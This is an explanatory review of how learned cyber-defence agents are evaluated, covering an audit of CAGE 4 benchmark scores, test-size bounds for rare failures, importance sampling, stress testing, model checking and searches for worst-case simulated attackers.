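The sparse rewards do not penalise interrupting users, and the ground truth score does not count interruptions, so whether the reward matches the goal depends on what the organisation wants. Bates and colleagues point out that sparse positive defenders restored machines less often than those trained on the standard MiniCAGE reward. They still restored something in two steps out of three, mostly machines that employees would be using. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the sparse positive defenders restored machines 100 times per episode, compared with 88 for defenders trained on the plain dense reward and 81 for those trained on the dense reward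 with action penalties.

Each of these defenders also faced the same scripted attacker in testing as in training, with the same order of play. The Yawning Titan attacker always entered at the same machine, which suits a policy that routinely restores that machine. The MiniCAGE attacker was always B-line, so the experiments don't show whether a sparse reward would reduce the losses that defenders trained on B-line suffer against Meander. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt and do not take turns, and they do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

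They attribute part of the success to every episode starting with a clean or nearly clean network, so the defender receives the reward at the start and only has to learn to keep it. Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards for the same reason, though the two papers share authors. A live network may already contain an intruder when the defender is deployed. In CAGE 4, the attackers have a permanent foothold, so the defender would never receive a reward for having no compromised machines.

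## What an audit of the CAGE 4 defenders found

A CAGE 4 score reflects lost work more than compromised machines, so a defending team may lose no points for an intruder who stays on a workstation without disrupting anything. According to *CAGE Challenge 4*, the documentation from TTCP, the defence partnership that runs the challenges, a team loses points when a simulated employee cannot work, when one tries to use an unreachable or compromised service, and when an attacker disrupts a machine. The team loses 1 to 5 points for most of these events, but 10 for failed work or a disruption in the operational zone of the current mission.

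Researchers rank CAGE 4 defenders by their average total penalty per episode. Rice and colleagues wanted to measure what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender, but found they first had to work out what this average measures. They audited the two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

### Two defenders that anyone can run

Each defender is a team of five agents. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the design behind KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, with machines as nodes, and applies the same learned weights to every node. A defender built this way can protect a network with more machines than it trained on, regardless of the order in which the machines are listed. Wolk and colleagues had found that swapping a few CAGE 2 machines badly hurt their defenders' performance. When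 King and colleagues shuffled all of them, the scores of their two most flexible models changed by less than 2%. A third version, which relied on a fixed order, fell to about the level of random play.

They also slowed the two CAGE 2 attackers so that each skipped about half its turns. In the worst case, this made the competition winner's penalty about 20 times larger, because its controller misclassified the slowed Meander attacker as B-line and selected the wrong specialist. King and colleagues' defender did about as well as before or better.

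H-MARL Expert divides the job into sub-tasks, such as investigating the network and recovering machines. A separate learned policy handles each sub-task, and a top level chooses among them.

KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, and H-MARL Expert appeared afterwards. They became the reference defenders because none of the four teams ahead of KEEP released its code.

Rice and colleagues ran both released defenders in containers with fixed software versions. They tested each defender for 100 episodes with each of four seeds (numbers that fix a program's sequence of random choices).

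| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | -193.68 | -191.34 | -202.61 to -180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | -129.53 | -131.34 | -140.61 to -122.08 |

Both published scores fall within the intervals, so the released defenders perform as their developers reported. But the intervals are about 20 points wide, and only 4.65 points separate the top two leaderboard entries. If the leaders' scores vary as much as KEEP's, a test of 100 episodes can't show which is better.

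These differences are small on the benchmark's full scale, since a team that does nothing averages -6,593. The audit therefore casts doubt on rankings among good defenders, but not on whether they are better than no defence.

Rice and colleagues used their own recorder to look beyond the averages. At every step, it stores the reward and the action that the simulator carried out for each agent. In runs of KEEP alone, it also stores what each agent observed and which machines the attacker controlled. In the later supervised runs, it stores the supervisor's orders.

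### Orders that never run

In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five steps and planting a decoy takes two. TTCP requires agents to wait for one action to finish before starting the next, but the simulator does not enforce this. If an agent chooses another action while it is busy, the simulator drops that action without queueing it or reporting an error, but still deducts a point if it was a Restore.

In the following invented example, an agent is restoring server A when the attacker breaks into server B.

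| Step | Order | Result | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Restore A | Starts, and finishes at step 14 | 1 |
| 11 to 14 | Restore B, once per step | The simulator drops all four orders | 4 |
| 15 | Restore B | Starts, and finishes at step 19 | 1 |

The team loses six points while restoring two servers. An agent that waited until step 15 would have restored both at the same times and lost two points. An agent that ordered the second Restore only once, at step 11, would also have lost two points, but server B would have stayed under the attacker's control.

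An agent may have no direct way to know that its last action is still in progress. The simulator flags unfinished actions, according to CAGE Challenge's official tutorial *Taking an Action*, but the observation format that TTCP documents for learning agents leaves this flag out. The format covers the mission phase, firewall settings, alerts on each machine and messages from other agents. An agent that relies on it has to keep track of how long its own actions take.

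KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers wrote extra code that reads the flag. Rice and colleagues turned this code off to measure its effect. The scores below come from a single set of 100 episodes, so they differ slightly from the reproduced scores above.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | -187.32 | -136.43 |
| Score without the check | -286.90 | -282.41 |
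| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Increase in the Restore charge | 103.45 | 145.98 |

Without the check, KEEP ordered 181 Restores per episode instead of 77, and nearly all the extra ones went to busy agents. The added charge accounts for the whole loss. The result is even clearer for H-MARL Expert, whose agents carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes with and without the check. Its penalty more than doubled without the check, although nothing on the simulated network had changed.

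The one-point charge for each Restore also matters with the check on, making up 41% of KEEP's penalty and 27% of H-MARL Expert's. KEEP's more frequent Restores account for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders. Without the charge, KEEP would score about -110 and H-MARL Expert about -99. Rice and colleagues caution that this breakdown does not explain why KEEP restores more often.

A penalty for restoring is defensible, but this one can count the same downtime twice. According to a comment in the code, it accounts for downtime, yet the team already loses points when employees can't work during a Restore. The penalty is also missing from TTCP's penalty tables, so a reader of the leaderboard would not know that it separates the two defenders.

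At least one published defender seems to have given orders that never ran. In 2025, Castro and colleagues tested a language model on CAGE 4, leaving Sleep out of its options to keep it active. They grouped 499 decisions from one episode by the reasons the model gave. In one group of 101, the common theme was that the agent was still setting up a decoy, but the model ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator drops such orders when the agent is busy.

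### How much of a score is chance

The evaluation program fixes the randomness in the simulated network but not in the defender. KEEP draws its actions at random, so the same command can give different scores. Rice and colleagues ran one two-episode test twice and got scores of -196.5 and -181.

To measure this effect, they ran KEEP four times on the same 100 episodes and changed only the seed for its own draws. Differences between episodes, such as easier and harder layouts, had a standard deviation of 21.03 points. Differences between runs of the same episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so the share of the variance that comes from KEEP's draws is

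59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

The 95% interval for this share is 71.6% to 99.8%. The share includes all the later effects of a draw. For example, if KEEP restores one server rather than another at step 20, the attacker and the employees face a different network from then on.

A few episodes varied far more than the rest. The median episode had a standard deviation of 36.5 points between runs, and the most variable one had 335.4. In that episode, the same defender could do well or badly from the same starting network, depending on its own random draws. Someone who stepped through it once in a debugger could mistake a lucky run for a reliable response. Replaying it with several policy seeds would show how much the outcome varies.

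Averages over 100 episodes are steadier, but their standard error is still about 6.3 points. Two runs of the same KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. In one pair of runs, one did better than the other in 66 of 100 episodes, which a standard significance test would treat as a real difference.

When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of sampling from its policy, its score fell from -187 to -552. Rice and colleagues don't explain this drop. It may have happened because a policy without randomness can keep repeating an action that isn't working.

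KEEP's copy of the evaluation program has another fault, which reduces the variety of test cases. If the program splits a 100-episode test among 12 parallel processes, the test contains at most 12 different scenarios. If the user also sets a seed, the program runs the same scenario 100 times. Rice and colleagues know of no published score produced this way.

### Retraining KEEP

Testing one released policy can't show how much the result depends on chance in training. The training program published with KEEP also makes runs hard to repeat, because it doesn't fix the random seeds of the processes that run the episodes. It starts every episode from the same network layout, although the benchmark varies the layout, and it discards 20 of every 25 episodes it generates. The published files don't show that this program produced the released policy, which may have been trained differently.

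Rice and colleagues set fixed random seeds, corrected the layout fault and then trained KEEP from scratch. After 2,000 updates, three runs that differed only in their seeds scored -316.72, -218.71 and -189.97. Only the third matched the released policy. The first and third were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may come from differences in learning speed.

The busy check also affects what KEEP learns. In four pairs of training runs, the policies trained without the check were ahead after 100 updates but behind at 200, 300 and 400, even when Rice and colleagues tested them with the check on. The cause is unclear because the check changes several things at once. With the check on, the training program skips busy steps and adds their rewards to the agent's next decision instead of the action that was running. With it off, every step counts as a decision, and the policy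 is penalised for every Restore it sends to a busy agent.

### Which Restores were correct

An average penalty does not show whether a defender restored the right machines. Some researchers therefore also report *recovery precision*, the share of recovery actions that were correct, though the result depends on how they define a correct action.

Rice and colleagues scored the same KEEP episodes by two criteria. Under the true-state criterion, a recovery is correct if the attacker controlled the machine just before the action finished. Under the evidence criterion, it is correct if an alert had named the machine since its last Restore or Remove.

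| KEEP's action | Correct by true state | Correct by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| Remove | 24.1% | 53.9% |

More than half of KEEP's Restores were on machines the attacker did not control. This is still much better than chance, because at a typical step the attacker controlled only 18.9% of the defended machines. The Removes did only slightly better than chance.

The evidence criterion is easier to meet because alerts stay valid until the defender acts on the machine, and ordinary employees trigger false alerts. A defender that responds slowly accumulates many flagged machines, and restoring any of them counts as correct. In supervised runs against the standard attacker, 38% of the defended machines were flagged at a typical step, and the attacker controlled only 28.5% of those.

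The lower figure may understate how well the defender chose its actions, because a Restore prompted by a false alert counts as a mistake even if it was reasonable given what the defender could observe. A large gap between the two figures suggests a problem with the alerts, whereas low precision under both criteria would suggest a problem with the policy.

A published precision is hard to interpret without the criterion for a correct recovery. The 2026 ACDZero paper reports a precision of 71% for its defender, which plans ahead with a tree search, and 61% for KEEP. The paper does not define a correct recovery, and its figure for KEEP matches neither of the two above.

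High precision does not guarantee a good score either. Rice and colleagues paired KEEP with a scripted supervisor that had access to the true state and ordered a Restore whenever the attacker controlled a machine. Restore precision rose to 65.2%, but the score fell to -520.29, 333 points worse than KEEP alone. The supervisor sent about 402 orders per episode, but only about 74 ran. When it sent orders only to idle agents, the agents still carried out exactly the same actions, and the score was within 5.5 points of KEEP's, a difference that chance could explain.

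Rice and colleagues also made a timing error when they first calculated precision. They used the true state at the end of each step, which is also where the ground truth score had revealed a blind spot in the usual reward. By then a successful Restore had already removed the attacker, so it was counted as wrong, and KEEP's precision came out below 1%.

### Three conclusions about supervision

Dropped orders had the largest effect on the supervision experiment. In its main version, a scripted supervisor sent an order to an agent, then left that agent alone for at least 32 steps. For the first month, the supervisor sent orders without checking whether the agent was busy. Rice and colleagues later made it wait until the agent was idle. They ran most of these tests against Wrecker, a more destructive attacker, because the standard one leaves a supervisor little to recover.

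When the supervisor didn't wait for agents to be free, KEEP's agents carried out 60.5% of its orders and H-MARL Expert's carried out 35.8%. The main reason for the difference is that H-MARL Expert's agents were busy 53% of the time, compared with 39% for KEEP's. When the supervisor did wait, both teams carried out about 99% of its orders. Waiting improved the score by 172.7 points per episode for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert. Part of this gain came from avoiding unnecessary pauses, because without waiting, the supervisor gave no new orders for 32 steps after each dropped order, as if the order had worked.

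Rice and colleagues had drawn three conclusions from the earlier runs, and none of them held up well.

| Early conclusion | Supervisor did not wait | Supervisor waited |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert benefits less from supervision than KEEP | Recovered 14% of the loss Wrecker adds for H-MARL Expert and 49% for KEEP | 59% and 67% |
| Orders spread over time achieve more than a burst | 8.3 points per order when spread out, 3.1 in a burst | 13.3 and 11.2 |
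| Decoys do harm under supervision | Defender with decoys scored 244 points lower than one without | 41 points lower |

The first difference almost disappeared on a second measure, which compares each supervised team with a scripted defender that knows the true state. On that measure, the supervisor closed 74% of the gap for KEEP and 73% for H-MARL Expert.

Once the supervisor waited, the burst scored 163 points higher than the spread-out orders because it completed more Restores. It had looked inefficient because only 15 of its 77 orders per episode ran.

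The decoy comparison involved two hand-written defenders. Planting decoys kept the agents busy, so they missed more orders, both the supervisor's and their own. One of Rice and colleagues' two statistical tests indicates that the remaining gap of 41 points is real, and the other does not.

Against the standard attacker, a supervisor that didn't wait lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 24.3 points, while one that waited made no detectable difference.

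Rice and colleagues also tried holding an order until the agent was free, as an operator's console might do. This worked as well as waiting to decide for KEEP, but it lowered H-MARL Expert's score by about 30 points, perhaps because some orders were out of date by the time they ran.

The benchmark's standard record contains only the actions that ran, so a dropped order appears there as Sleep. To find dropped orders, an examiner has to record the orders separately and compare the two lists. The standard record also hid the penalty, because it leaves out step-by-step rewards. The official code reference, CAGE Challenge's *SimulationController*, lists a function that breaks the score down by machine, but Rice and colleagues found that it only produces an error.

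### What a published score should come with

Rice and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score to disclose five things:

1. The exact version of the defender and its code, and whether it is the released policy or a retrained one.
2. Whether the policy draws its actions at random or always takes the most probable one, the seeds and number of episodes, and what any reported spread measures.
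3. What was scored, by what rule and on which scenario, including the criterion behind any precision figure.
4. The attacker.
5. Whether action counts refer to orders or to actions that ran, how many Restores there were of each kind, and whether the Restore charge applied to every agent.

The audit checked five published comparisons against the first four items. One is the 2024 leaderboard, and the others come from 2026 papers on ACDZero, the attacker-search framework Trident, a layered defender called HC-MARL, and a test of automated attackers by Shaikh and colleagues. None of the five includes all four items.

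| Comparison | Examples of what is missing or unclear |
|---|---|
| Leaderboard | Versions of the defenders; seeds; how actions were chosen |
| Trident | Which settings produced its retrained KEEP |
| ACDZero | Definition of a correct recovery; why KEEP's spread is so small |
| HC-MARL | Scenario differs from its rivals'; seeds |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Version of H-MARL; seeds; spread of the results |

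The HC-MARL comparison shows how such gaps can affect a ranking. The HC-MARL paper reports scores of -131.6 and -146.2 for two versions of its defender, next to -181.62 for H-MARL, but the H-MARL score is for a weaker variant, H-MARL Meta. H-MARL Expert's published score of -129.53 is better than both HC-MARL scores, although its lead over the better one is within the noise. HC-MARL also uses seven agents at its lowest level, whereas the standard scenario has five.

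Another table in the same paper lists about 230 Restores per episode for the version that scored -146.2. The penalty for that many Restores would exceed the version's total reported penalty. Either the paper's scores leave out the Restore penalty, or the scored runs used far fewer Restores. Rice and colleagues had not asked the HC-MARL, ACDZero or Trident developers about these discrepancies, so some may have simple explanations.

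### The maintainers' earlier replies and the audit's scope

The benchmark's maintainers had discussed parts of the problem before the audit. In April 2024, they confirmed to a user that the simulator ignores further orders while an agent is busy, and described this as intended. In reply to another report, which mentioned the cost of a Restore, they wrote that they would probably update the documentation and leave the code unchanged. They explained that changing the code would make it impossible to compare agents after the challenge.

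That is a good reason not to change how the simulator calculates scores. But Rice and colleagues also propose listing the Restore penalty in the documentation and recording the reward and true state at each step, and neither change would alter earlier scores.

The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders. CAGE 2 can't have the same fault, because its actions finish in a single step. Rice and colleagues leave open whether Cyberwheel has it. They did not run a defender that relies only on the documented observation format, so it is unknown how much dropped orders would hurt such a defender.

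The supervisor was always a script, and in the tests described here it knew exactly which machines the attacker controlled. A human supervisor would have to work from the same unreliable alerts as the defender and would need time to decide. But a human might notice that an order had no effect and send it again.

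## How many test runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

Like any test, the CAGE 4 audit covered only episodes that someone had run. A defender with a clean test record may still have a fault that shows up once in several thousand intrusions. Testers can use probability theory to calculate the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test, and they have ways to lower that figure other than simply running more episodes.

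### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the tester decides beforehand what counts as a failure, such as losing the operational server, and the defender fails in a fraction p of all episodes. The probability of getting through n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a tester runs n episodes and sees no failures, they can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than about 5%. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is accurate once n is above about 30.

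The table applies the bound to the test sizes from earlier sections. Researchers mostly report averages for these tests rather than failure counts, so the last column assumes that no episode failed.

| Test | Episodes | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hammar and Stadler, emulator | 5 | 45% |
| CAGE 4, one standard evaluation | 100 | 3% |
| Hammar and Stadler, simulator | 500 | 0.6% |
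| CAGE 2, each attacker and episode length | 1,000 | 0.3% |

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of not appearing in a 500-episode test, since 0.999^500 is about 0.61. If the defender then faces 100 real intrusions that resemble the simulated ones, the fault has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once.

Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A fast simulator can run three million episodes. In the KTH emulator, where an intrusion begins after 50 minutes on average, even 3,000 episodes run one after another would take more than 100 days.

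Testing can take more episodes than training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a policy to keep a simulated human body standing. After just under 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run about 330,000 test episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once.

The bound covers all episodes together and gives much less information about any one situation. If a situation arises once in 1,000 episodes, a 1,000-episode test has a 37% chance of not containing it. If it comes up once and the defender copes, n is 1 for that situation, and the defender could still fail there up to 95% of the time. Lowering that bound to 3% takes 100 occurrences without a failure, which requires about 100,000 ordinary episodes or 100 episodes that the tester starts in that situation.

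The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's evaluation program can produce a 100-episode test with only 12 different scenarios. If the failure depends entirely on the scenario, n is 12 and the bound is 22% instead of 3%. The count has to start again whenever someone retrains the policy, even to fix a failure that the test found.

The same arithmetic applies to training runs. McFadden and colleagues recommend training at least five policies with the same setup, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. If none of the five has a particular fault, up to 45% of future training runs could still produce a policy that has it. With 20 policies the figure is 14%, and with 50 it is 6%. This matters to an organisation that plans to retrain its defender whenever the network changes.

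### Why nobody can check every case

Checking every possible observation once would avoid relying on chance, but a CAGE 2 observation has 2^52 patterns, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 143 years.

Leaving out impossible patterns still leaves too many to check. Each machine's four bits allow 16 patterns, but only 12 are meaningful, because there are three kinds of activity (none, scan or exploit) and four levels of access (none, unknown, user or root). Thirteen machines then allow 12^13 patterns, or about 107 trillion, and going through them all would still take more than three years. The rules of the network exclude many more, but finding out which ones requires exploring everything the attacker and defender can do.

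The list is far longer for a policy with memory, because the policy can respond differently to the same observation depending on what came before. There are up to 10^28 possible pairs of consecutive observations, and an episode has 30 to 100 steps.

Even a complete list would only contain the policy's actions, and not whether they were right, which depends on the true state.

### Making rare events common

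Testers can get more from each episode by making dangerous conditions more frequent and then correcting for the change. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. If p(x) is the normal probability of the conditions x in an episode, and q(x) is their probability in the altered test, each episode receives the weight

W = p(x)/q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the total number of episodes.

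A hypothetical defender fails only when three things happen in the same episode: the detection system misses an exploit, a backup job hides the intruder's login, and the exploit immediately gives root access. These events are independent and each has a probability of 0.05, so all three occur in 0.05³ of episodes, or 1.25 in 10,000. The tester then raises each probability to 0.5.

| | Normal test | Altered test |
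|---|---|---|
| Probability of each condition | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Episodes with all three, per 10,000 | 1.25 | 1,250 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | (0.05/0.5)³ = 0.001 |
| Episodes needed for a 10% relative error | about 800,000 | about 700 |

The last row comes from the standard error. When every failure has the same weight and a fraction f of n test episodes fail, the relative standard error is the square root of (1 − f)/(nf). Setting it to 10% gives n = 100(1 − f)/f. In a typical altered test of 700 episodes, about 88 fail. Multiplying 88 by the weight of 0.001 and dividing by 700 gives an estimate of 1.26 in 10,000, very close to the true rate.

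### When nobody suspects the dangerous combination

The tester in this example knew which three conditions to make more common. Suppose the defender also fails when three other conditions coincide, each again with a probability of 0.05, and nobody has thought of them. The true failure rate is then about 2.5 in 10,000. The altered test leaves these other conditions at their normal rates, so there is a 92% chance that they never coincide in 700 episodes. The tester would then report a failure rate of about 1.25 in 10,000, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%.

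In the other 8% of tests, the estimate can be far too high. If the second combination appears in an episode with none of the first three conditions, that episode has a weight of (0.95/0.5)³, or about 6.9, because the altered test made such episodes rarer. This single failure would raise the estimate to about 99 in 10,000, roughly 40 times the true rate. The method is still correct on average over many tests, but an organisation normally has only one result.

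*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of rare harmful outputs from language models, calls this problem under-coverage. The altered test may produce many more failures than a normal one and still give a useless estimate, because it undersamples a kind of failure that accounts for much of the true rate. If the tester sets the probability of some dangerous condition to zero, the estimate is wrong even on average.

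Uesato and colleagues suggest running a normal test alongside the altered one as a safeguard, and using the normal test's estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs. It helps catch fairly common failures that the altered test overlooks, but a normal test would usually miss the second combination in the example too.

### Learning where to look

In guided failure search, a program learns which conditions lead to failure, instead of the tester guessing them. A good policy rarely fails, so the program has few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used earlier versions of the same policy, which had failed much more often during training. They trained a neural network on those failures to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. The search draws many possible starts, runs the one with the highest predicted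 risk, and repeats this until the policy fails.

They tested the method on the standing policy and on policies that drive a simulated car around randomly generated tracks. For the median policy, the search found a car crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing, an improvement of about 198-fold. It found a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing, an improvement of about 3,100-fold.

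The same predictor can guide importance sampling. The best choice is to sample starting conditions in proportion to their normal probability times the square root of their failure probability. Estimating the standing policy's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The gain is much smaller than in the search because a search needs to find only one weak spot, while an estimate has to account for all of them.

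Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient unless the finished policy fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. A defender that has learned to handle every noisy attack might fail only against silent ones, which its earlier versions rarely lasted long enough to encounter.

Starting conditions may also be a poor guide to how well a network defender will perform. In the CAGE 4 audit, about 89% of the variance in KEEP's scores came from its own random draws. If its serious failures follow the same pattern, even the best possible prediction from the starting conditions would narrow the search for them only slightly.

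*Adaptive stress testing* intervenes throughout the episode instead. A second program, often itself trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances step by step and tries to find the most probable sequence that makes the system fail:

maximise P(disturbances), subject to the system failing

For a network defender, the disturbances could be missed alerts, the timing of backup jobs and whether each exploit succeeds. A failure that needs three independent events of probability 0.05 would rank as more likely than one that needs a single event of probability 0.00001. This ranking suits an intruder's decisions poorly, because an intruder who knows of a weakness can choose the rare state every time.

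*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing at the time. They searched for the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close, and passed the results to the development team.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to a ship's collision avoidance system. The tester steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. It is penalised for missing the ship under test, and also for abrupt changes of course, to keep the traffic plausible. Like a network defender, it sees only part of the true state. A tester with a memory caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic cases, and two without one caused them in 58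 and 54. The testers had trained on these same cases, and a gap of 10 in 100 could be chance. Because the tester was steering the other ships toward a collision, the 68% doesn't measure how often the ship would have accidents in normal traffic.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two guided search methods also found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing had found none. One was adaptive stress testing. The other, a related method, trains a diffusion model (the type of neural network behind many image generators) to produce disturbances that cause failures.

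*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured how much a diffusion model misses when it is used to search for failures. Up to 21% of the sensor errors the model generated led to a collision, and its coverage of the known failures was 0.80. It missed some very rare failures with unusual sideways movement, so even a successful search can miss the rarest cases.

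A search also needs a signal to follow, and the reward is often a poor one. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a well-trained policy earns high rewards nearly everywhere. They start with tasks that people judge to be hard, such as a landing with a higher initial speed, and spread the remaining tests evenly over the other possibilities. This cut the testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. The even spread matters because a policy can pass a hard task and fail an easier one. Some of the failures they mapped formed large blocks, while others were isolated points that could not be predicted from a task's apparent difficulty.

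Claims about how many failures a search has found also need checking. *DreamTest* (2026) gives two reasons the count may be too high. A failure recorded during training may no longer occur with the finished policy, and a search that starts from known failures may find them again. Its remedy is to rerun every case with the finished policy and count only new failures.

No published study appears to have used importance sampling or adaptive stress testing on a learned network defender. The nearest equivalent is *Trident* (2026), which searches for damaging attackers because fixed scripts miss a defender's weaknesses.

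When a guided search finds no failures, the tester cannot apply the 3/n bound, because the search did not draw its episodes independently from normal conditions. The result shows only that this particular search did not find a failure.

### Model checking a learned policy

An analyst can use model checking to prove that a failure is impossible, or to calculate its exact probability, within a mathematical model of the network. The analyst writes down the possible states, the actions, and the probability of each next state. Adding a trained policy removes the choice of action, which leaves a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

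*COOL-MC* (2026) describes a tool that builds this chain for a neural network policy. It starts at the initial state, queries the policy for its action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. A program called Storm then calculates the probability of the event. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm works on the whole chain rather than on sampled runs, so the only error is a small numerical one.

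A small invented example shows the calculation. An intruder has user access to a server, and the policy responds with Remove at every step. Remove works 75% of the time. When it fails, the intruder gains root with probability 0.2 and otherwise remains an ordinary user. Let x be the probability that the intruder ever gains root:

x = 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.8x)

The solution is x = 0.0625, so the policy satisfies the requirement "root access in at most 10% of intrusions" but would violate a 5% limit. Random testing would need about 1,500 episodes to estimate this probability with a 10% relative error. Storm solves a system of such equations, one for each relevant state, and a rare event needs no more equations than a common one.

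Recent applications are outside network security. *COOL-MC* checks policies for maintaining a group of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) checks policies that choose treatments for patients with sepsis. The sepsis paper also removes one input at a time and recalculates the patient's probability of survival. This resembles the ablation study on the CAGE 2 specialists, but the result does not depend on which episodes were sampled.

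The main obstacle is *state explosion*: each added machine multiplies the number of states, so a model soon becomes too large to store. Including only the states that the policy can reach helps considerably, but it helps less when the policy draws its actions at random, because the chain must then include the consequences of every action it might draw. An analyst could simplify the problem by making the policy always take its most probable action, but the result would be a different defender. KEEP's average penalty nearly tripled when Rice and colleagues ran it that way.

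### A proof for a network of five machines

Nobody appears to have published a model check of a trained neural network defender. The closest work, *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026), proves a property of the computer network instead. It examines whether any strategy could keep a small network safe against every attacker that the model allows.

The network has a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker can spread to a neighbouring machine or take a machine offline, with a limit on how often it can do the latter. The defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect or repair a machine. It must keep at least three machines running and must never let the attacker compromise or destroy both the database and the backup server.

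To construct the proof, a program works backwards from the positions that already break these rules. It marks those positions, then marks any position where the attacker can move to a marked one or where every move by the defender leads to one, repeating this step until nothing changes. If the starting position is still unmarked, a safe strategy exists. If it is marked, no strategy can guarantee safety, and no amount of testing could establish this.

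Hsain and Almuhammadi tried five versions of the network, and all five were defensible. In the basic version, the defender could guarantee safety from 47% of the positions that did not already break a rule. From the rest, the attacker could force a violation within four moves.

The model has 150,000 positions for five machines. Each machine can be in five conditions, so a network of 13 machines, the size of the CAGE 2 network, would have about 59 billion positions under the same rules. The model is also simpler than CAGE 2 because no action has a random outcome.

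The proof also assumes that both sides see everything. In one of the five conditions, an attacker controls the machine without the defender's knowledge, yet the safe strategy may depend on whether a machine is in that condition. The proof therefore leaves out cases in which an attack looks exactly like normal activity. A real defender could lose a network that the proof classes as defensible, because the defender cannot tell which position it is in.

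A defender can also satisfy the rules while the attacker controls most of the network. Hsain and Almuhammadi trained an attacker and a defender against each other while preventing both from leaving the safe positions. The proof had the same result for two networks, but an average of 23% of machines stayed clean when every machine was connected to every other, compared with 81% in the basic network without a forgotten VPN link from the gateway to the workstation.

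## Searching for the attacker a defender handles worst

The proof for five machines covered every attacker its model allowed. Nobody can produce such a proof for a network the size of CAGE 4, so some researchers look for the attackers that do the most damage against a given defender. Ordinary tests can miss these attackers, because a measured failure rate applies only to the attacker used in the test.

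### When an intruder can choose the rare case

How often a defender fails in a particular situation depends on two probabilities:

P(failure) = P(the attacker reaches the situation) × P(the defender fails there)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a scripted attacker reaches a certain situation once in 10,000 episodes and the defender fails there 80% of the time. The failure occurs in 0.008% of test episodes. An intruder who can reach the same situation in half of all attempts would succeed in 40% of attempts, or 5,000 times as often, against the same defender policy.

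This argument depends on four assumptions:

- The intruder's own actions can bring the situation about.
- The intruder knows of the weakness or can find it by experimenting.
- The intruder can tell when the situation has arisen, or doesn't need to.
- The weakness still exists when the attack happens. Retraining may have removed it.

An intruder's success can depend partly on luck. The defender in the importance sampling example failed only when three events of probability 0.05 coincided, one of which was a backup job hiding the login. An intruder who controls only the timing of the login can make it coincide with the backup job, which raises the chance of success from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 400. The intruder would still need 277 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and the security team could notice any of them.

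Finding a weakness by experiment also takes many attempts. The CAGE 4 search described below used 2,400 simulated episodes against a defender that never changed. An intruder could hardly run that many attacks on a live network unnoticed, so they would need a copy of the defender and a simulator to run it in. Anyone can download both for KEEP and H-MARL Expert. An organisation can keep its own policy secret, but an intruder might steal it or train a similar one. A weakness in the similar policy might not exist in the original, since separate training runs of KEEP produced policies with very different scores.

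### A search that uses language models

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, published in August 2026) uses three language models for this search. The first summarises the log of an earlier simulated attack. The second, the planner, proposes a strategy based on the summary. The third turns the strategy into a program, which the simulator runs against the defender. The training software compares eight strategies proposed from the same summary and adjusts only the planner, making strategies with above-average results more likely.

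The planner's reward adds points for the attacker's successes, such as gaining root or disrupting a machine, and subtracts points for failed actions. It does not include the defender's score, but in CAGE 4 the correlation between the two was between -0.87 and -0.94. An intruder with a simulator could therefore run such a search without knowing how the designers score the defender.

In CAGE 4, the strategies change only the settings of the standard attacker, mainly how often it takes each action and which machines it prefers, so the search covers new mixtures of existing actions but no new kinds of attack. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each defender.

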